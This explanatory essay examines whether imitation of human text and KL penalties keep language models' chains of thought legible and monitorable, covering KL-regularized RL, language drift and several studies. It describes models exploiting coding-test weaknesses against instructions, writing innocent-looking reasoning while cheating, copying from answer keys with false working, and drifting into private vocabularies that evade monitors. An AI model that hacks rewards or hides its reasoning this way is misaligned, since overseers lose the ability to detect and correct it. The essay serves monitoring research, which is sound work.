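# Whether imitating human text keeps language models' reasoning readable

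## What is legible reasoning, and why might imitating human text produce it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, in anything from a few lines to many pages. They split the problem into parts, try an approach, check it and backtrack. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Developers of these "reasoning models" mostly reward the final answer, not the working, yet the working is usually in ordinary language.

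Overseers have come to rely on reading models' reasoning. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a coding test before it cheats, a person or a second model reading along can stop it. This requires the reasoning to be legible, meaning that a competent person or another model can follow what the text says. The usual explanation for this legibility is that models learn to write by imitating an enormous body of mostly human text, and they keep writing like people when they reason. How long the reasoning stays readable depends on how much of that imitation survives later training.

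### How a model learns to write its working

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words tend to be single tokens, while Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

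Take the sum 17 × 24, and suppose that a web page in the training data works it out as "340 + 68 = 408". In pretraining, the long first stage, the network goes through such pages and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If it gave "408" a probability of 0.95 after "340 + 68 =", the loss there is about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If another page jumps from "17 × 24 =" straight to "408", and the network gave that a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3. The loss for a whole passage is the sum, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

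L = −Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower this sum over trillions of tokens. The network learns knowledge as well as wording, since it needs some arithmetic to do well at predicting the next word of "The square root of 4 is", an example from Jurafsky and Martin.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) traces it to work by Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. If the five tokens of "340 + 68 = 408" get probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the average loss is 0.31 nats and the perplexity is 1.36. This means the network's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as an even choice among 1.36 tokens.

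Next-token prediction is literally a form of imitation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out the standard result that the expected loss on a document equals the entropy of the text distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. Entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Because the network can't change the entropy of human writing, it can reduce the loss only by matching that writing more closely. A perfect predictor would imitate human writing perfectly, including its arithmetic errors.

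A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model with no further tuning. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with more next-token training, on questions paired with good answers. One example might pair "What is 17 × 24?" with two tidy lines of working and the answer, 408. Many developers then use preference tuning, which rewards the style of answer that human raters like.

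Many developers now insert midtraining between pretraining and these later stages. The term is loose, and *OctoThinker* (2025) cites a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase on more specialised data, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. In practice, developers increase the share of science, code and worked reasoning, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes. The model might see thousands of multiplications like 17 × 24, each written as steps followed by an answer. The developers of *EngGPT2* (2026) filtered their midtraining data to keep the steps clearly separate from the answer.

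Midtraining can include text that people didn't write. *OctoThinker* lists the use of large-scale synthetic data among the purposes of midtraining. A model that learns from another model's worked solutions imitates people only indirectly, and it can pick up habits that no person had.

The last stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts 17 × 24 several times, say sixteen, and a program checks only the final answers. In its summary of Lambert's chapter on reasoning, his publisher Manning lists answer matching and unit tests as typical checks. Attempts that end in 408 score 1 and the rest score 0. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable, including the working. An attempt that goes through 340 + 68 gets the same reward as one that rambles about something else before giving 408. Developers often add a penalty for departing from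 a fixed reference model, but that penalty doesn't measure whether the working makes sense either.

### Readable, true, and useful to an overseer

Legibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness and monitorability. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer, and monitorable if it contains enough information for an overseer to predict or detect some behaviour of interest.

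An invented example shows how these can occur separately. Suppose the model is given 17 × 24 on a computer that also holds the answer key, and an overseer wants to know whether it copied the answer.

- The model copies 408 from the key and then writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". Anyone can follow this. As an account of where the answer came from it is false, and the overseer learns nothing about the copying. The text is legible only.
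- The model does the multiplication honestly, in a private shorthand whose every mark holds a partial result it needs. The text is faithful, but nobody can read it and the overseer cannot rule out copying.
- The model copies and writes a garbled paragraph that never mentions the key. It happens that the word "lantern" turns up in nearly all the runs where it copied and in almost no others. An overseer with a few hundred labelled runs can catch the copying from that one word, so the text is monitorable while being neither legible nor faithful.

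In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the legibility of reasoning from 0, for gibberish, to 4. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get full marks if a reader can follow it. They separately graded "coverage", which is whether the text includes every step a reader would need to reach the same output. On hard problems, five models from 2025 scored between 97% and just under 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. This is good evidence that the reasoning of that generation of models was readable by default, though the researchers graded only problems that the models had solved. The legibility grade also requires more than readability, since flawless reasoning in Chinese on an English question scores zero.

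In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, and they say that it does not require faithfulness. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, so faithful reasoning in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the innocent ones scores 0.855, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

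Real models can also have one of these properties without another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked DeepSeek-14B to look for security flaws in code. They then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade its analyses, giving the jury the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out tasks, the jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have agreed 53% of the time.

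In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program overflow its buffer. The claim was easy to read, and the jury accepted it. An audit and an independent expert both rejected it because the functions that measure the string and those that copy it stop at the same null character. Interfering with an internal signal tied to the "there is a vulnerability here" step changed the model's verdict in 15 of the 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random interference. This is some evidence that the stated step affected the answer, yet the monitor still did badly. The samples are small and only one jury was tested, but the results are enough to show that success on one property doesn't guarantee success on another.

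### The case for optimism

Imitation most directly affects legibility. A pretrained model starts with human words and human ways of reasoning with them, such as splitting 24 into 20 and 4 or rechecking a doubtful step. Reinforcement learning has to build on these because it can only reward attempts the model produces, and the early attempts look like human working because the model has learned little else.

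Imitation also gives us a reason to expect the words to mean what they appear to mean. The text a model writes goes back in as input, through the same network and in the same form as text from a user, so "340 + 68 =" has the same effect whoever wrote it. In pretraining, the network learned to use such text in one way, to predict how a human author would continue. In a footnote to *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), an essay about OpenAI's first reasoning model, the alignment researcher Abram Demski writes that an earlier model takes in its own chain of thought "the same way it interprets human input". If the working improves the answer, the most likely explanation is that the reasoning in it helped.

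By 2022, safety researchers were making a stronger version of this argument, that a model that only predicts text would reveal any plan to deceive an overseer in what it writes. Such deception takes a long plan, and the network can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce a token, so the plan has to pass through the written text. To hide the plan in innocent-looking words, the model would need a motive and a code. Its training data contain almost no such codes, because people rarely write out reasoning that others could not decipher with some effort. Inventing a code would itself take a long piece of reasoning, which would appear in the text before the code was ready to use.

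The same argument treated reinforcement learning as the threat. Reasoning that only has to lead to a high reward need not be readable by anyone, and a later model trained on that text would learn to read and write it. Fabien Roger developed this idea in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, arguing that text pretraining and slight fine-tuning let a model use writing to multiply the number of steps it can take, and that other ways of getting that increase would probably be hard and uncompetitive. He still called such systems "not safe by default".

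An early objection was that human writing records the results of thinking much more often than the thinking itself. An answer sheet may give 408 without showing the multiplication, so training a network to predict answer sheets pushes it to do internally the calculations that people do on paper. Defenders of the argument replied that well before a model could plan a deception silently, it or a weaker model could do equally demanding work in writing, where people could watch. This reply is about timing, so it weakens as models improve.

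By 2025 much of the field backed the optimistic case, though with a warning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, claims that on hard enough tasks today's models must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought." The second claim rests on imitation. The paper grants that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings, but says the "natural language prior" from pretraining keeps this from happening in practice. On easier tasks, where a model could manage without writing out its reasoning, the paper relies only on the model's tendency to think out loud anyway.

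Korbak and colleagues also explained why unscored working is worth reading. A final answer that announced an intention to cheat would lose reward. Working that nobody scores is under no such pressure, and models do write things like "Let's hack" in it. They saw several ways to lose this:

- more outcome-based training, which moves the pressure away from text that people wrote or judged
- rewarding the working itself for looking good
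- leakage from training on the answers, since the same weights produce both
- new designs that reason in numerical vectors and need no words

They asked developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions, even if that meant going back to an earlier version of a model when monitorability fell during training.

Some of this has happened. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) announced OpenAI's release of most of its test datasets in April 2026. The warning about fragility has also held up. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, which reports that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour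 than in earlier models. This is a fall in monitorability, which could happen even if the text remained just as readable.

### Two doubts

Reinforcement learning may pull the text away from human language. Demski's essay argues that o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, including both sounder reasoning and what he calls self-prompting, where a phrase makes the right answer more likely for reasons unrelated to its meaning. If attempts at 17 × 24 that open with some stock remark happen to reach 408 slightly more often, training will make the model use that remark more. With enough training of this kind, the model could "learn a new internal language". Demski quotes Andrej Karpathy's quip that when the training is done properly, models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought".

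The essay argues that such a language could arise but offers no example of one. A commenter replied that o1 seems to rely heavily on what it learned in pretraining when it decides what to try next, so it can't easily discard it. Moving far from human language would therefore take a great deal of reward data. The commenter thought that automatically checked mathematics might supply enough, but that more ambitious goals come with less. The disagreement is largely about how much reward training it takes to outweigh what a model learned in pretraining.

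The other doubt is that text can stay human-like and yet carry no reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split models' solutions to mathematics problems into steps, had the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike. Both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise a possible mistake, one in the problem set-up and the other in the coordinates of a point. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with a marked effect were fairly rare. Language models that tried to identify them from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

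These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a step can be necessary even if it doesn't change the odds of a correct answer. If a model nearly always gets 17 × 24 right, writing "340 + 68" doesn't measurably improve its odds, because it would have written that or something equivalent in almost every continuation, but it might still be unable to get 408 without that step.

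## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

When a model is trained with a penalty for departing from a reference model, a short calculation gives exactly how much reward it takes to outweigh what the model learned earlier. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. If the reference writes readable reasoning, a policy kept close to it should too.

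### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces a text y, and π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference does. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the average, over texts the policy writes, of how much likelier each text is under the policy than under the reference, on a log scale. If the reference gives "408" a probability of 0.5 after "340 + 68 =", the policy gives it 0.9, and we group all other continuations together, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models would give 0.51, so the order matters. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that developers estimate the divergence over a whole text by generating text with the policy, scoring the same tokens under both models and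 taking the difference in log probability.

Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for a text, E is the average over texts the policy writes, and β sets how much reward justifies each nat of departure. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substitute this for the reward in J. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

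J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity in one line, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for an agent's whole trajectory.

The optimum multiplies the reference's probability for each text by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then renormalises. Suppose the reference gets 17 × 24 right in 20% of attempts, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.5, the factor for a correct answer is e², about 7.4, and the model is right 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the model is almost always right. With β = 0.001, the factor has 435 digits. Whatever β is, two texts with equal reward keep the relative odds they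 had in the reference.

Models write one token at a time, so it helps to have the same result for a single token. Adding up π* over every way a text could continue gives

π*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) exp(Q(x₁, …, xₜ)/β)

Here Q is the expected future reward if the model writes xₜ and then continues optimally, minus the penalties on later tokens. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start on the working ("17 × 20 = 340") or to guess at once, and that it ends up right 90% of the time when it starts the working and 20% when it guesses. With β = 0.5, Q is about 0.95 for starting the working and 0.41 for guessing, so the optimal policy starts the working 75% of the time, up from 50%. The token "17" gets no reward itself and becomes more likely only because it tends to lead to a right answer.

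Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Training searches for the policy closest to that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. On this reading, human-like wording is part of the prior and survives except where the reward provides strong evidence against it.

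The same paper explains that with no prior, when only the reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. A model that multiplied 17 by 24 in a hundred different ways would lose no reward by settling on one. This would happen even with a perfect reward function, because the objective doesn't reward variety or fluency. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β.

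### From dialogue agents to reasoning models

Researchers met this problem before large language models existed. When they trained dialogue agents on reward alone, the agents' sentences became less fluent and more repetitive. Researchers later called this movement away from ordinary usage "language drift". Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to counter it, calling the method "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in their 2019 work on dialogue.

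Daniel Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2019. They trained a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then trained a language model to score well on it without moving too far from where it started. According to Lambert, they chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during training, raising it when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds ended up at the same divergence, which made them comparable.

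The penalty had a purpose here because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from the original model will exploit its errors. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, the penalties raised the reward model's score but brought the outputs no closer to what people wanted.

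Training for reasoning models kept the penalty, with a small, fixed β. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the first widely used open reasoning model, gives a β of 0.001. Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt at a question with other attempts at the same question. Lambert notes that GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss, whereas earlier RLHF subtracted it from the reward.

### The price of a strange word

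Suppose that reinforcement learning makes one odd word 8,344 times more likely than in the reference model, a figure measured in a heavily trained reasoning model. Each use of the word then adds ln 8,344 ≈ 9.03 nats to the KL term. That sounds prohibitive, since an ordinary word whose probability doubles adds only 0.69.

But the penalty averages over everything the model writes. If the word turns up once per 1,000 tokens, it contributes 0.009 nats per token. Every other word becomes slightly less likely to make room for it, which subtracts 0.001, so the net divergence is about 0.008 nats per token, or 80 nats over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. With β = 0.001, the total penalty is 0.08, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the word helps the model solve nine more problems in every hundred, the average reward rises by 0.09, which outweighs the penalty.

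The formula for single tokens gives an even lower threshold at each position. The optimal policy makes a word 8,344 times more likely if the word raises Q by just 0.001 × 9.03, or about 0.009, above the level the model could expect before choosing a word, which is less than one extra success in a hundred attempts.

The result depends on both assumptions. At one use per 100 tokens, the habit would incur a penalty of 0.80 and would rarely be worth it. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current β in Open-Instruct, an open-source training library. At that value, even the rare word would incur a penalty of 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. (Training programs scale rewards differently, so such comparisons are rough.) A KL penalty limits the total strangeness of a text but not the strangeness of any one word, and a coefficient as small as DeepSeek's leaves room for a vocabulary that no reader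 would recognise.

### What the penalty does not measure

A KL penalty compares word probabilities, and no penalty of that kind can detect semantic drift, a change in what words are used to mean, if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a policy comes to use "let me check the total" as its cue for copying from an answer key, but still writes the phrase with the same probability as the reference model at every point. If the rest of its reasoning also matches the reference model's probabilities, the divergence in the reasoning is zero.

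The penalty for leaving things out is also small. Suppose the reference model mentions the answer key in half of its attempts, and the policy learns never to mention it but otherwise writes as before. The KL divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats for the whole text. At β = 0.001, the penalty is less than a thousandth of the reward, even though an overseer who relied on those mentions would lose all of them.

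A change of language also adds less to the KL penalty than one might expect. The reference model scores each token given the text so far, so the switch from English to Chinese may add several nats, but continuing in Chinese adds little because a good imitator would predict more Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case that fits this. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone with the penalty in place, but its reasoning was still hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The added reward slightly lowered performance.

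The reference for a KL penalty is often a later model than the pretrained one. In a typical recipe, it is the model after midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, perhaps on reasoning that other models wrote. The penalty therefore measures drift from that model rather than from human writing, and it doesn't discourage any odd habits learned in those stages.

The reference does not always stay fixed, either. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as training goes on, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, and the policy almost stops improving. Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy lets learning continue, while the penalty still helps keep outputs varied and prevent overfitting to accidental patterns in the reward.

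*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, with the reference reset to the current policy between rounds, have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Each round, run to its optimum, multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the exponent is kr/β. R1-Zero's schedule has 26 rounds, which would reduce its β of 0.001 to an effective value of about 0.00004 if every round reached its optimum, though 400 steps are unlikely to be enough for that. Resets and a lower β aren't interchangeable in practice. In the paper's experiments, they gave similar scores on the reward model, but resets did significantly better on the true reward.

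Resetting the reference nearly eliminates the KL penalty for making an odd word more common. A word that becomes 41.5% more common in each of 26 rounds ends up about 8,344 times as common. In the last round, when it reaches one use per 1,000 tokens, the reference already contains most of the increase, so the penalty over 10,000 tokens is about 0.0005, compared with 0.08 without resets.

### Dropping the penalty

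Many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty. The best-known early case is *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* briefly argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning long chains of thought can move a long way, so the restriction "is not necessary". Readability isn't part of its argument.

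DAPO scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where ordinary GRPO with the same starting model scored 30. The paper breaks down the gain by technique but doesn't include removing the KL penalty as a step, so the result doesn't show how much that helped. During training, very long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, and the standard way of averaging the loss gave each token in a long attempt too little weight to discourage this. DAPO changes the averaging so that every token counts equally.

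Developers differ on whether to keep a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, finds that most of the papers it covers keep one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps one with a corrected estimator, and reports that the best strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Lambert describes a clearer move away from the penalty in 2026 among models that use tools. The GLM-5 team dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0).

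These developers now control a different kind of departure, between the copy of the model that generates text during reinforcement learning and the copy being updated. The copies differ slightly because generation and training use different software, and because the text may be several updates old by the time it is used. Over a long task with many tool calls, the differences add up and can wreck training. In TMax, the instability was absent in tasks of fewer than five turns and grew beyond ten. Recent methods therefore ignore tokens or whole attempts on which the two copies differ too much. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, discards failed attempts when the divergence between the sampling model and the current one exceeds a threshold.

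This regularisation compares the policy with a version of itself from shortly before, much as if the reference were reset at every step, so it does nothing to keep the model near human text. A slow drift can stay below any such threshold and continue indefinitely.

A related technique may help readability more directly. DeepSeek-V3.2's training excludes the least probable tokens when sampling attempts, and applies the same exclusions when updating the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this kept the language of the reasoning consistent. This is probably because training can't reward a token the model never samples. The report gives no figures for the effect, though, and an excluded token could eventually pass the cut-off if its probability rose for another reason.

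### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained with reinforcement learning can stay close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used only a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most sharply in mathematics.

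Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in an image-classification experiment small enough to run to completion, and 71% in the language models.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science task. Two trained the model on its own attempts and two on text written elsewhere. In each pair, one method also used wrong answers as examples of what to avoid, but this made little difference. Training on the model's own attempts kept it much closer to the original. This is expected, because reinforcement learning can reward only the model's own attempts, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever text it is given.

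They also prove a theorem for a simplified case. Suppose there are finitely many possible outputs, the reward is 0 or 1, and the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Then, under some further technical conditions, training converges to the policy in the set that is closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those that always succeed. If the model can represent every policy, the closest one is equivalent to sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers.

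That policy would be very readable, because its working would be the starting model's own, filtered for success. It would also be very close to the starting model. If the starting model is right one time in five, filtering moves it by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, for the whole answer. Even a model that is right one time in a million would move by only 13.8 nats. The odd word in the earlier example takes 80. A model that picks up such a habit has moved much further than it needed to, for reasons the theorem leaves out. The policies a neural network can represent don't form a convex set. Its parameters are shared across problems, so a phrase reinforced on one can spread to the rest. It also learns from a limited and noisy sample of attempts.

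The experiments show that reinforcement learning moved these models less than supervised fine-tuning did. They are weaker evidence that it moves models only a little, because the training was modest by the standards of frontier models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour at frontier scale is unknown. *DAPO*, by contrast, remarks that long reasoning training can take a model far from its start. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting on standard benchmarks, not whether anyone could still follow the reasoning. A model could keep its score on a common-sense test and still write a chain of thought full of private vocabulary.

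### When the penalty hides the reasoning

A KL penalty can hold too little in place, but it can also hold the wrong thing. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught a small version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits with written working, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to stop treating the number as if it were shorter. A standard penalty kept pulling the probability of the right choice at these points back toward its original level. Weakening the penalty where the original model was unsure fixed much of this, and the model learned considerably better. The study used a model with only 85 million parameters and one arithmetic task, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it matters.

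In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported a more troubling case in what they call a preliminary investigation. They trained models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them honestly. The tests had three known weaknesses. The researchers described these in the instructions and asked the model not to exploit them, but rewarded it only for passing the tests. They trained with and without a KL penalty (β = 0.02), using three random seeds for Olmo-3-32b and one for Qwen-2.5-32b. They then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched what the code did.

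The models learned to exploit the tests with or without the KL penalty, but the penalty changed the reasoning they wrote beforehand. Olmo's chain of thought generally discussed the exploit before using it when there was no penalty, but with the penalty Olmo was consistently more likely to write as if it were trying to solve the problem and then submit code that cheated. Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

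This can happen because the penalty acts like a small extra reward for each token that is likely under the reference model, and text about cheating seldom is. When an exploit is simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, writing about it adds no reward and still increases the penalty. The optimal policy therefore gives an unusual answer, which brings the reward, and keeps the reasoning as ordinary as possible. This account fits the measured divergence on the reasoning tokens, which was much lower in the unfaithful runs. The result should be different for an exploit that the model could find only by working it out in text, because the reward would then depend on that text.

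The researchers tried two remedies. Applying the penalty only to the code cut the unfaithful share to about half. That is a large improvement, but if pressure on the reasoning tokens were the only cause, one would expect Olmo to reason as faithfully as it did with no penalty. Adding a small deduction for unfaithful reasoning, 0.5 against a reward of 4 for a successful exploit, made the reasoning almost completely faithful. This trains the model directly on the judge's verdicts, and UK AISI is unsure what other effects that might have. The models that cheated openly were easier to monitor, but they showed about three times as much misbehaviour on separate tests as those that cheated silently.

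This result may not generalise far, because the same three exploits worked on every problem and the models may have memorised them. Real training environments are more varied, and developers try to filter out exploitable weaknesses. On the other hand, when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on other environments with known exploits, the models could almost always find one without any written reasoning.

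It is also unclear how many developers this effect applies to. UK AISI lists DeepSeek and Kimi among those that use a KL penalty or an equivalent per-token term, but Lambert, in his lecture, describes Kimi's recipes as having none. The leading closed developers don't publish this detail. A company that says it applies no training pressure to the chain of thought may still use a KL term that acts on every token of it, and UK AISI recommends that such statements cover these implicit rewards too.

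## How does text that does no work get into the reasoning?

A KL penalty can fill a chain of thought with human-sounding text that has no effect on the answer, even when there is no cheating for the text to leave out. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(Q/β). If Q, the expected future reward minus later penalties, is the same for every possible next token, the factor cancels:

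π*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = π_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) exp(Q/β) / exp(Q/β) = π_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

So wherever the choice of words makes no difference to the reward, the best policy copies the reference model.

Suppose the reference model and the optimal policy have both reached 408 while working out 17 × 24, and both will submit 408 no matter what they write before that. If the reference model would write "Let me double-check" half the time, the optimal policy will too, and it will then redo the multiplication as the reference model would. The check looks like one a person would write, but it doesn't affect the answer.

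The penalty is therefore best at keeping text human where the wording doesn't affect the reward. Where it does, exp(Q/β) can outweigh the reference model's probabilities, especially when β is as small as DeepSeek's.

In a comment on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), emanuelr compares unneeded text in the reasoning to the behavior of a program trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The program starts with a policy that fires the rockets at random. According to emanuelr, it keeps firing them at random after it has landed, because this keeps it close to the original policy. Perhaps the incentive to stay close to a human-like model similarly keeps unneeded text in a chain of thought.

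emanuelr argues by analogy and gives no measurements or experiments on language models. The rockets might also keep firing without any pressure to stay close to the original policy, since training doesn't select against behaviour that doesn't affect the score. The lander started from random noise, but a language model starts from human writing, so the analogy implies that idle text would read normally. emanuelr, however, suggested the analogy as an explanation for "weird artifacts".

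Without a KL penalty, nothing in the training objective keeps idle text from changing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a model trained only on whether its answers are correct can move any distance from human language without losing reward. The reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, so the reasoning can change freely as long as that probability doesn't fall. They also prove that drift has a finite limit in supervised fine-tuning, where the reasoning itself counts towards the loss.

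The theorem shows only that drift is possible. It also measures drift broadly, using the KL divergence between the model and human language, with the two taken in the opposite order from the training penalty. By this measure, a model that always wrote out 17 × 24 in the same clear way would have drifted far, because it would almost never use the other ways people write it.

### One reward for every token

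Whether useless text spreads in practice depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. The usual methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. In GRPO, this credit, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

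Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Every token in the successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and every token in the other seven gets about −0.38. If the successful attempt contained the decisive step and then repeated the word "illusions" four times, the update reinforces the repetition as strongly as the step. The update also discourages any correct steps in the failed attempts. *InT* (2026), which proposes a remedy, describes both errors.

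Most of these errors cancel out over many updates. Suppose that after the decisive step the model repeats a word 10% of the time, and that the repetition has no effect on success. Each successful attempt with the repetition makes the repetition more probable, and each successful attempt without it makes it less probable. Each increase is nine times as large as each decrease but happens one-ninth as often, so the average change is zero. According to Lambert, training often runs for thousands or millions of batches, so the errors have many chances to average out.

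Useless text can still end up in a model's reasoning in several ways. A phrase may happen to appear in a few early successes, which makes it more common and gives training more chances to reinforce it. A phrase that helps on some problems can also spread, through shared parameters, to others where it does nothing. And text can remain after it stops being useful. Because the model draws each token at random, a token can be associated with success after the same preceding text only by luck or by changing the odds through what comes after it.

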